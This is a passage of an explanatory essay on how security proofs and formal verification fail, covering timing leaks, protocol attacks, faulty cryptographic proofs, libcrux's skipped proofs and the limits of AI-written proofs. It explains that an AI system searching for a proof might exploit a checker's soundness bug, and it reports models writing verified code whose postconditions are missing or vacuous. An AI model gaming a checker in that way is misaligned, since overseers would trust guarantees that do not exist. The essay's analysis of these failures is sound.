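*Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) describes how heat can make a processor's speed reveal secret data. A processor's temperature depends partly on how many of the bits in the numbers it handles are 1s. If the processor gets too hot, it lowers its clock speed, and an attacker can measure the delay. A calculation that always takes 3 million clock cycles lasts 1.000 milliseconds at 3.0 gigahertz and about 1.034 milliseconds at 2.9 gigahertz. A theorem that the number of cycles does not depend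 on the secret is still true, but the elapsed time does depend on the secret.

In *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack*, Intel researchers Liu, Chawla and Chakraborty (2022) demonstrated a similar leak. They inferred secret data from a version of AES, a standard cipher, that always takes the same number of cycles. The attacker did not need special privileges on the machine.

Later work extended these attacks to other cryptographic methods. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) reports that one attack recovered hints about intermediate values in a version of Kyber, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. But the survey also notes that Hertzbleed's signal is coarse and hard to exploit. Hertzbleed therefore weakens the reasoning behind constant-time code more than it endangers most programs written that way.

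Heiser and colleagues excluded power and temperature from their plan for time protection. Buckley and colleagues did the same, on the grounds that exploiting them generally requires access to the machine or at least being near it. But Hertzbleed turns differences in power use into differences in time that an attacker can measure over a network. Because an operating system can't erase heat the way it erases a cache, even a finished proof of time protection would have to assume that one program's secrets do not affect the clock speed at which another program runs.

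### Proofs of arithmetic after the Pentium bug

Intel's Pentium processor was found in 1994 to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a lookup table in its dividing circuit lacked several entries. The chips matched their design, so the error was in the design itself, and a proof comparing that design with the rules of arithmetic could have caught it. Intel later adopted formal verification for its arithmetic units. Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported in 2009 that proof had become the main check on the part of the Core i7 processor that executes instructions, replacing much of the usual testing.

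Proof suits arithmetic because some errors are too rare for tests to find. At a smaller processor company, engineers who were verifying a circuit for adding floating-point numbers found a bug that affected exactly one pair of numbers. The proof takes less than an hour to run, whereas simulation would almost certainly have missed the bug. Arithmetic was also where the VIPER proof had stalled, partly because nobody had yet built up a library of theorems about strings of bits. (A correct circuit still rounds its results, which matters for proofs about neural networks that assume exact arithmetic.)

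Such proofs are possible because a digital design, considered as a network of logic gates, and its specification are both mathematical objects. This includes the designs of caches and predictors. Spectre exploited parts of the digital design that earlier models had left out, and the seL4 group is now modeling them. Hertzbleed depends on current and heat in real silicon. Engineers can model those too, but they have to measure a particular chip to find out whether it behaves like the model. An adder proved to give the right sum for every input may still use more power for some inputs than for others.

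Kershaw wrote in his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that "ultimately physics makes its own rules". VIPER's designers put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into getting the design right. They built a version that runs in pairs and halts if the two chips disagree, which protects against one of them breaking down. Both chips may still fail together if they share a design fault, which a proof can rule out.

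## How were cryptographic protocols broken despite security proofs?

A cryptographic protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages so that an attacker cannot read, alter or forge them. Attackers search for whatever the designers' model leaves out. They found such omissions in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the remote-login protocol SSH and Wi-Fi, all of which researchers had formally analysed. They also broke the encryption standard OCB2, whose proof turned out to be wrong.

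### What a security proof shows

Most cryptographic proofs are conditional. They show that breaking a protocol would be about as hard as solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) divides such a proof into four parts: an exact description of the protocol, a definition of the attacker, a list of assumptions, and the argument that connects them.

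Security proofs often define the attacker through a game. For encryption, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and has to tell which it was. Guessing succeeds half the time. The attacker breaks the scheme if it succeeds with probability at least ½ + ε within a fixed time and number of requests for other encryptions.

The argument is called a reduction. It shows how to use any program that can win the game to build a second program that solves the hard problem. The second program plays the game with the first and uses its answers. So if nobody can solve the problem, nobody can win the game.

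The second program is usually slower than the first or succeeds less often, and this loss weakens the guarantee. If the loss is a factor of 2⁴⁰ and the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁸⁸ steps.

Other proofs assume perfect encryption, meaning that nobody can learn anything from an encrypted message without the key. The question is then whether an attacker can still cheat by intercepting, replaying and rearranging messages. The analyses of Needham–Schroeder and the Wi-Fi handshake were of this kind.

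### Needham–Schroeder and the dishonest user

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 that lets two users of a network confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for a user but only that user can decrypt it. Each user also picks a nonce, a random number for use in a single run of the protocol. Once A and B have each other's public keys, they exchange three messages:

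1. A sends B a nonce, N_a, together with A's name, encrypted for B.
2. B sends back N_a and a new nonce, N_b, encrypted for A.
3. A sends back N_b, encrypted for B.

Only B can read the first message, so when N_a comes back, A takes this as evidence that B is there. B draws the same conclusion about A when N_b comes back.

Researchers analysed the protocol in BAN logic, which tracks what each participant is entitled to believe. For example, if you believe that only you and B know a number, you may conclude that an encrypted message containing it comes from B. The analysis found that A and B could treat the two nonces as secrets known only to them. But the analysis assumed that the participants were honest, and the logic's inventors had stated that it did not deal with untrustworthy ones.

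*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) describes how an intruder, I, who is a legitimate user of the network, can impersonate user A to user B. A starts an ordinary session with I. The intruder decrypts A's first message and sends its contents to B under A's name. B's reply is encrypted for A, so the intruder cannot read it but can forward it to A, who expects a message of that form from I. A decrypts it and returns B's nonce, N_b, to the intruder, who uses it to finish the exchange with B. B now believes it is talking to A. If B is a bank, the intruder can include the nonces from the exchange in a request to move £1,000 out of A's account.

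A follows the rules throughout, and nobody breaks the encryption. Putting B's name in the second message fixes the protocol, because A expects the intruder's name there and rejects the forwarded message.

At first Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe (1996) supported the conjecture with a model checker, which found the attack on the original protocol but none on the repaired one. A model checker can examine only a small system, so Lowe also proved that if the small system is secure, a system of any size is too. Unlike the BAN analysis, this proof included a dishonest user in its model.

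### SSH and the encrypted length

SSH encrypts remote logins and other traffic between computers. It divides the data into packets and encrypts each one, including the 32-bit number at the start that gives the packet's length. A message authentication code, a kind of checksum that only someone with the key can compute, lets the recipient detect tampering.

Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) showed in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* that SSH's authenticated encryption scheme was insecure by cryptographers' standards, because an attacker with enough control of the network could tell which of two chosen messages someone had sent. They proposed several modified versions and proved those secure, so their proofs did not cover SSH as standardized.

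In the proof's model, the recipient takes in a complete packet, decrypts it and returns either a message or a single kind of error. The model omits the length field. But a real SSH server has to decrypt the length to determine how much data to wait for, and it can check the authentication code only after the whole packet has arrived.

Albrecht, Paterson and Watson (2009) turned this into an attack in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*. The attacker copies an encrypted block from a connection and sends it again as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts the block and treats its first 32 bits as the packet's length. The attacker then sends data a little at a time until the server reports an error. The amount of data sent reveals that length, and because the encryption links each block to the one before it, the attacker can work out 32 bits of the original text.

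The attack seldom works against OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, because OpenSSH first rejects implausible lengths and closes the connection. An attempt recovers 32 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁸, about 1 in 262,000, whereas a blind guess would be right about once in 4.3 billion tries. A simpler version recovers 14 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁴, about 1 in 16,000. A blind guess would be right equally often, but the guesser wouldn't know when it was right.

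Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times from an unmodified server, but recovered 32 bits only after altering the server to make success more likely. The risk is greatest for a program that reconnects automatically and sends the same password each time, since an attacker could recover 32 bits of the password within about 16,400 connections.

The new attack recovered unknown text, while the attack described in 2002 distinguished between messages that the attacker already knew. OpenSSH's developers understated this difference when they responded, before seeing the technical details, that the new attack looked substantially similar to the 2002 weakness. One of the versions that Bellare and colleagues had proved secure would also have been vulnerable if added to OpenSSH in the obvious way.

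Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, repaired the model by letting the attacker deliver a packet in fragments and by making the amount of data the recipient waits for depend on the decrypted length. They proved that SSH with counter mode, a different way of encrypting a series of blocks, is secure in this model. OpenSSH already preferred counter mode by then, but many servers did not change. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, scanned the internet in late 2015 and found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack. About 20,000 more were vulnerable to a new attack that bypassed OpenSSH's countermeasures.

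The Terrapin attack, which Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk published in 2023, exploited another omission. Each side of an SSH connection counts packets to detect missing ones. The count starts during the opening handshake, before encryption begins, and SSH did not reset it afterwards. An attacker could insert a harmless extra message into the handshake and later delete the first encrypted packet, making the two counts match again. With some of SSH's encryption methods, neither side detected the deletion. A proof about the encrypted connection that assumes both counts start equal does not cover this attack. The repair resets the counts when encryption begins.

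### Wi-Fi and the reinstalled key

WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, likewise combines a handshake with an encryption method. In the handshake, a laptop joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point to confirm that both know the network's password and to set up a fresh key for their traffic.

He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) formally proved, in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, that the 802.11i handshake keeps the key secret and that each side is who it claims to be. Other researchers proved the encryption method secure. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), Matthew Green asks how an attack was still possible. Vanhoef, who found the attack with Frank Piessens, said in his talk *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) that nobody had proved the handshake and the encryption method secure in combination.

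The handshake proof did not model the moment when a device installs the key and starts to use it. The encryption method needs a nonce for each packet, which in Wi-Fi is a counter that starts again from a fixed value when a device installs a key. The key and the nonce together determine a string of bits, k, which the device combines with the message m to produce the encrypted packet c:

c = m ⊕ k

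The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of the result is 1 if the two bits being combined differ and 0 if they match. If a device uses the same nonce twice with the same key, two packets share the same k. An eavesdropper can combine them, and k cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Anyone who knows one of the two messages can then read the other.

The access point resends the third handshake message if it gets no confirmation from the laptop. When the laptop receives the message again, it reinstalls the same key and resets its counter. Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker can cause this by blocking the confirmation, and radio noise can also cause it. The attack, called KRACK, does not reveal the key or let anyone impersonate either side in the handshake, so the 2005 theorem is still true.

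Vanhoef and Piessens argued only informally that their suggested countermeasures would work. The IEEE standards body adopted a slightly different one, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both their own countermeasures and the IEEE's. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented a model that includes key installation, resent messages and a power-saving mode that had provided another way to reset the counter. The attacker in this model can also exploit repeated nonces, so encryption is no longer treated as perfect.

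They first confirmed that KRACK succeeds in the model when the countermeasures are missing. They then proved that certain later countermeasures keep the keys secret and the handshake authentic. Reproducing known attacks is a useful test of any model, since a model in which they fail is missing something. But passing this test does not show that the model is detailed enough to include attacks nobody has thought of yet.

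### OCB2, where the proof was wrong

OCB2 is a method for encrypting a message and protecting it against forgery in one efficient operation. It appeared in 2004 with a security proof, and the International Organization for Standardization included it in a standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker could forge messages after obtaining the encryption of one message, almost all of which the attacker already knew. They confirmed the attack on OCB2's reference code.

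The attack used no information from outside the model, such as timing measurements or error messages. It was a forgery of the kind that the theorem was supposed to rule out, so the theorem was false. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) explains that one of OCB2's building blocks is secure only when used under certain restrictions. OCB2 sometimes violates them, and the proof did not account for this. The attacks of 2018 did not break the secrecy of messages, but the 2019 paper describes attacks that do. Two related methods, OCB1 and OCB3, do not have the flaw. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2018) called the story of OCB2 "terrifying", though he noted that OCB3 seemed safe.

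Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable security proofs that contained errors. Seven had appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, two of the field's leading conferences. An error in the proof for OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes blame a culture of rushed conference papers, in which proofs usually go into appendices that reviewers are not expected to read. A faulty proof does not always mean an insecure scheme, and researchers have repaired some of these proofs without changing the scheme. Machine checking is a natural remedy, although people have found bugs in verified cryptographic code.

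### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes had begun their criticism much earlier, in *Another look at "provable security"* (2007, first posted in 2004). They argued there that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. They objected particularly to the word "proof", because outsiders take it to mean certainty and do not expect to question it. They preferred "argument", because it encourages people to check the reasoning.

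Some theorists took this as an attack on rigorous analysis. Jonathan Katz, Yehuda Lindell and Oded Goldreich have credited rigorous proof with turning cryptography from an art into a science. Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject cryptographic proofs because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics. But Koblitz and Menezes quote that remark with approval. They accept that proofs make designers more precise and rule out whole classes of attack, and that a failed attempt at a proof sometimes reveals a weakness. The two sides disagree mainly about what a designer who has a proof can justifiably tell users.

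To pair two Bluetooth devices, the owner checks that both display the same six-digit number. In 2009 Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this method was secure. The devices calculate the number from points on a curve that they send each other. In Lindell's proof the calculation used both coordinates of each point, but in Bluetooth it used only one. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann announced that an attacker could change the other coordinate in transit. The displays would still match, and a quarter of the time the devices would end up with a key that the attacker knew.

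The critics have the stronger argument in this example. The case for the importance of Lindell's theorem depended on people using Bluetooth, but the Bluetooth on their devices differed from the protocol he described. A defender can still fairly reply that the theorem was true of that protocol.

In 2006 Mihir Bellare proved that NMAC, a close relative of the widely used authentication code HMAC, behaves unpredictably if a simpler function inside it does. His proof uses a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody has a practical way to find. Koblitz and Menezes argued that the simpler function must therefore also withstand attackers who have such information, and these attackers are much stronger than real ones. Bellare had estimated that, for one version and messages of up to about a million blocks, the guarantee held for roughly 2⁴⁴ queries, but Koblitz and Menezes calculated that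 it held for at most 2²², or about four million.

Bellare answered that his framework had always allowed such reductions and that he had not expected readers to be unfamiliar with this. His answer defends the theorem, which Koblitz and Menezes had not claimed was false, but it does not justify the larger number, which an engineer would have used. Neither number corresponds to an actual attack on NMAC.

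The SSH case is more favourable to proofs than the critics' examples suggest. After Wei Dai reported a weakness in the standard, Bellare and colleagues looked for a secure alternative that needed few changes. They proved four modified versions secure, and three of these also resisted the 2009 attack, which the model used in the proofs did not include. Albrecht and colleagues caution that resisting one attack does not prove security against similar ones. Still, the versions that had been analysed, even incompletely, did better than the original standard, which had not been analysed.

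### Standard assumptions

A reduction replaces the question of whether a protocol is secure with the question of whether the proof's hardness assumption is true. Cryptographers therefore like to base many protocols on a few well-known problems, such as factoring and the discrete logarithm problem. The discrete logarithm problem is to find x given g and gˣ in a suitable mathematical structure, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime.

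This makes it easier to divide the work. Someone who is good at factoring can test the assumption behind hundreds of protocols without reading any of them, and anyone who refutes it becomes famous. Years of failed attempts by many people are evidence for every protocol that depends on the assumption. The guarantees for learning agents described earlier have nothing comparable. Vignola and colleagues assume a bound on the error in an agent's starting model that differs for each robot and building, so nobody outside the project has much reason to try to refute it.

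Cryptographers do not always follow this practice. Koblitz and Menezes describe a growing tendency to invent a new problem for each new protocol. Few people study such problems, partly because solving one achieves little. A solution may remove the proof's guarantee without breaking the protocol, and the designers can then publish another proof based on a slightly different problem. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai have warned that this trend could lead to papers that assume the scheme is secure.

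When researchers examined such problems, many proved easy to solve. In 2013 a construction called a multilinear map, which relied on a new assumption, prompted a wave of new protocols. Its supporters proposed four variants of the assumption, and other researchers showed that all four were false. In another case, an encryption scheme's designers had claimed that an attack would take at least 2⁸⁰ steps. Martin Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private keys in 5 minutes for one choice of settings and 30 minutes for another.

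Long-established assumptions can fail too. Cryptographers once assumed that nobody could find two inputs with the same output for certain popular hash functions, which reduce a message to a short string of bits, but people eventually did. A large quantum computer could solve factoring and discrete logarithms, so standards bodies have been replacing the methods that depend on those problems being hard.

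An unrealistic assumption can also be reliable in practice. Many proofs treat a hash function as a random oracle, which returns a random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. No real hash function does this, and theorists have constructed artificial protocols that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real function. Yet Koblitz and Menezes, who are strict about assumptions, found no practical protocol that had failed for this reason in more than two decades. They trust the random oracle assumption more than some assumptions that papers call "standard" but few people have tried to break.

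## Can a checked proof establish the wrong thing?

The error in OCB2's proof went undetected for fourteen years, and a proof checker would almost certainly have rejected the proof. But a checker only confirms that a proof establishes the statement its users wrote. It does not check whether that statement matches what they meant or rules anything out. Developers can also set a checker to accept part of a project without checking it, as they did in the cryptographic library libcrux.

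### The errors in libcrux

The company Cryspen writes the libcrux library in Rust. It uses a tool called hax to translate the code into F*, a language with its own proof checker, and proves there that the code doesn't crash and computes what a specification requires. The library includes ML-KEM, the standardized form of Kyber, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures. Cryspen has verified many core parts of both, but not the whole library.

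In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code. One of these nine, an endianness bug, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Versions of the code for different processors ordered the bytes in a number differently. Signal keeps replacing its encryption keys during a conversation, and two phones that use different byte orders can end up with different keys and be unable to read each other's messages.

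Another of the nine combines an overflow like Bentley's with a repeated nonce like Wi-Fi's. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, a post by Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, that calls Cryspen "CE Labs", explains that hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter silently returned to zero and the nonces began to repeat.

The other four errors are in specifications and proofs. One concerns rounding. ML-KEM saves space by shrinking large numbers to a few bits and expanding them again later. To expand a d-bit number y, the American standard FIPS 203 multiplies it by q/2ᵈ, where q is 3,329, and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this with whole numbers alone:

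Decompress(y) = ⌊(q·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Adding half the divisor first rounds to the nearest whole number instead, and half of 2ᵈ is 2ᵈ⁻¹. Libcrux's specification added 1,664, which is half of q, rounded down, and is the right number for the reverse operation, which divides by q. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification therefore gives 1,664 / 2 = 832 instead of 0. With y = 1, it gives 2,496 instead of 1,665.

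The Rust code used the right number, so this mistake did not affect users. Because the correct code did not match the wrong specification, an attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the error. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that even a finished proof would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. But Cryspen's build settings made F* accept that part of the proof without checking it, and the mistake stayed in place from August 2024. When d is 11, the specification's formula agrees with the standard's on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0, so Symbolic Software also overstates the error when it claims that they disagree on every input.

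A second error is in the proof for a libcrux function that splits 24 bytes into sixteen 12-bit numbers, each between 0 and 4,095. A lemma, a smaller result used in a larger proof, stated that each number fits in a single bit and so must be 0 or 1. The programmer had apparently copied it from a lemma about a function that does produce single bits. The larger theorem gave the correct limit of 12 bits, but its proof used the false lemma.

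F* would have rejected this lemma immediately if it had checked it. But to save time, the build system skipped slow modules unless somebody changed a setting, and Symbolic Software found no automatic process that changed it. The project's status table still listed the module as fully verified, although a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax". IronFleet's build program also accepted proofs that its verifier had not checked, in that case because of a crash.

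In the third error, the specification of ML-KEM encryption leaves out a step that converts a polynomial from one representation to another, so it adds polynomials in incompatible forms. The fourth error is a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA. It undermines proofs about the version for Intel's AVX2 instructions because those proofs take certain facts as axioms, which the checker accepts without proof. A false axiom can undermine a proof even when the checker examines every other step.

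### Cryspen's reply

Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits and competes with Cryspen, which is a reason for caution about its tone and choice of examples. But it gives the file and line for each error in the ML-KEM proofs, and the code is public, so readers can check the errors themselves.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) replied to an earlier group of findings, before the firm announced any errors in the proofs. Bhargavan argues that proofs remove whole classes of bugs and let reviewers concentrate on what is left. The evidence comes from HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. Most of the bugs that users found in nine years were in the unverified lines. Twice, the developers also found errors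 in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. This fits the pattern that Fonseca and colleagues found in distributed systems.

Bhargavan also admitted writing one of the libcrux bugs, in a routine that replaces a special processor instruction on machines that lack it. The modern Arm machines used for testing have the instruction, so the tests never ran the replacement. The reply describes libcrux as a young library, not yet fully verified, with documentation showing which parts have proofs. It adds that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code and invites people to look for one. Symbolic Software did so and published three of the four errors described above.

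Bhargavan's claim still holds in a narrow sense despite the three errors in the ML-KEM proofs, because the Rust code was right and only the specification and the lemma were wrong. But Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips slow modules by default. Users who relied on the status table were misled about what F* had checked.

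Cryspen has since conceded problems with its advisories, the public notices that warn users about vulnerabilities, but not with its proofs. Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*. According to the same article, 58.4 per cent of deployed ML-KEM code has proofs that are actually checked.

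Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types and finds the same types in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The projects differ in how systematically they document what they have not proved, whether their automatic builds run the proofs, and how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover. The comparison suggests that such gaps are normal in verified cryptography and that a project can handle them well or badly. Skipped proofs are the easiest to fix, since running them takes only computer time.

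### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Cryspen's staff wrote their specification by hand. When Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude write proofs about 123 open-source libraries, they took the specifications from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that gives a library an input and checks whether the library crashes. Developers normally run the test on millions of random inputs, but Claude had to prove that it would succeed on every input.

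EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports theorems covering 239 test programs. For every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The theorems describe each program as single-threaded, with a fixed amount of memory, running under a model of Linux on RISC-V, an openly published processor design. The proof checker was Rocq, formerly called Coq.

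The work took a few weeks. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, and hundreds of bugs that Claude found and fixed after years of fuzz testing had missed them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the proof covers only the repaired version.

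The choice of processor is a more serious limit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. They also link them to glibc, the usual Linux version of the standard C library, while the proofs cover programs built with a simpler version called musl. A proof about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but it applies only to that compiled code. Compiling the same source for a laptop produces a different program, which the theorem does not cover.

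Leip's own project, at the security company Zellic, shows how much harder the usual combination of glibc and x86 is. The routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's x86 processor takes 316, with 45 jumps. Six weeks after starting, Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about complete runs of a small x86 program linked to glibc. The proof assumes one specific processor, no interference from outside the program, and a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory. The theorem also holds if the program crashes or gets stuck while glibc is starting up, before the main part of the program begins. Someone told only that the proof covers the program "end to end" would probably not guess this.

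Even on the right processor, the absence of crashes is a weak property. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would have it, unless an assertion in the test caught the mistake. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave, rarely cause a failure that automatic tools can detect. The same project produced a much stronger result, which would rule out the empty-file library. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published description of the format.

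AI-written proofs seem reliable within their limits. A team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, the verified zlib library whose runtime had a buffer overflow. The blog jmason.ie (2026) quotes the tester's finding that 105 million test runs produced no memory errors in the library's own code.

### Specifications that rule out too little

Suppose somebody proves the following about a sorting program:

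For every list x, sort(x) is a list.

This specification of sort is too weak to be useful in practice, because a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it. Adding that sort(x) must be in ascending order does not help, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require that sort(x) contain the same elements as x, each the same number of times. A checker accepts a proof of any of these versions, so if a project reports only how many proofs passed, readers can't tell which version it used.

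AI systems that write code and proofs together often produce the weakest kind of statement. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming exercises with a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025. The model writes each program in Dafny, the language and verifier that IronFleet used, and Dafny checks it before another tool translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues counted how many accepted programs had a postcondition, which states what must be true of a function's result, and how many had one that referred to a property defined in a separate specification.

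| Set of exercises | Programs Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had shown that the program was well formed and would finish, but nothing general about its answers. The examples in Li and colleagues' prompt have no postconditions either, and the model copied their form. Those examples contain sample inputs with expected answers, which Dafny assumes to be right during verification and tests only when the program runs. Most of the programs were good, with 92.6 per cent passing the basic tests on HumanEval, but the proofs had little to do with that.

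The last column of the table is a less reliable guide than the middle one, because a postcondition can be complete without referring to a separate specification, and a useless one can refer to a property that is always true. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge this. They list three things to check, in order: the verifier's acceptance, the link to a specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. They call a failure at each stage a "failure surface".

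A function that should return the largest number in a list illustrates a failure at the last stage. Its specification is named MaxCorrect but requires only that the result be at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any program whose postconditions do not refer to the specification. On two sets of exercises in Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 per cent) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) failed tests the system had not seen. A weak specification is the obvious explanation, though a fault in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also cause a failure. On the second set, they ran further checks on the 1,316 programs that had passed both the verifier and the tests, including trying the postconditions on right and wrong answers. Only 535 passed every check, so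 even when a program worked, its specification probably often did not describe the task properly. These figures come from one model, and newer models may do better.

People make the same kind of mistake. CLEVER tests how well AI systems write verified code in Lean. Its makers approved a reference specification for each of its 161 programming problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited the specifications with the help of AI agents and found arguable errors in 80 of them. A system with a perfect score on CLEVER would therefore have proved many programs correct against specifications that are arguably wrong.

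A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other, since any conclusion can be proved from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an example from a project to translate a mathematical reference work into formal statements. One statement, about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals (functions used in optics), looked faithful to the original when translated back into ordinary language. But its assumptions were that a list of the zeros was complete and that it was in a certain order, which could not both be true.

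The project now automatically tests for contradictory assumptions. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the old proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. The test can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use.

In pure mathematics, a reader can check that the formal statement matches the published theorem. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 290 machine-checked files with its AI-written mathematics papers in October, and that about 38 of them did not state the theorem claimed in the corresponding paper. Most software has no published theorem to compare with. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the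 specification, the model and the assumptions becomes the hard part of verification. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the audit of CLEVER supports their argument.

### Errors in the checker

A proof checker is a program, and it can have a soundness bug, which lets it accept a proof of a false statement. This is more serious than an ordinary bug because someone who can prove one false statement, such as 0 = 1, can prove any theorem, including that a faulty program is correct.

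Monniaux and Boulmé thought it highly unlikely that a bug in Coq would affect CompCert's proof by accident. That is convincing for proofs that people write, because people write proofs to understand why something is true. But an AI system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whichever one the checker accepts may exploit a flaw in the checker without anyone intending it to, if that is easier than finding a real proof.

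The usual protection is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people. According to Lean (2026), the project behind the proof checker of that name, disagreements between independent kernels reveal bugs that neither would have caught alone. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and no human has read it. According to Novaknown, six checkers have accepted it. If the proof were invalid, all six would need a soundness bug that it could exploit, which is very hard to believe unless they share code or a mistake in the underlying theory.

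Extra checkers cannot catch a wrong statement, because they all check the same one. So when Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it ran a second kernel and also compared the theorem with the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It also confirmed that the proof omits no steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A search for omitted steps would have found the false lemma in libcrux, because F* had skipped the lemma's proof, and a list of axioms would have pointed reviewers to the assumptions behind the AVX2 proofs.

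Finding the rounding error required comparing the specification with FIPS 203, which no proof checker can read because it is written in English and ordinary mathematical notation. A person could have found the error with a single example, since the standard expands 0 to 0 and the specification expanded it to 832.

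## What does a regret bound promise?

Most theorems about learning agents limit their regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the best policy earns ρ\* per step on average in the long run. Then the regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = T·ρ\* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, and so on. An agent that averages 0.7 over 1,000 steps when the best policy averages 0.9 has a regret of 200. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per step tends to zero as T grows, although the total may keep rising. If the regret is √T, for example, it is 1,000 after a million steps and a million after 10¹² steps, while the average falls from one in a thousand to one in a million.

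The reference policy doesn't have to be optimal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent with a mentor who may make mistakes, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) compares it with the best of several mentors. An agent can therefore have low regret because it does well or because the reference policy does badly.

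### UCRL2 in numbers

UCRL2 is a learning algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, designed for Markov decision processes with a limited number of states. It works in rounds:

1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from everything it has observed so far.
2. It considers every decision process that is statistically compatible with those observations.
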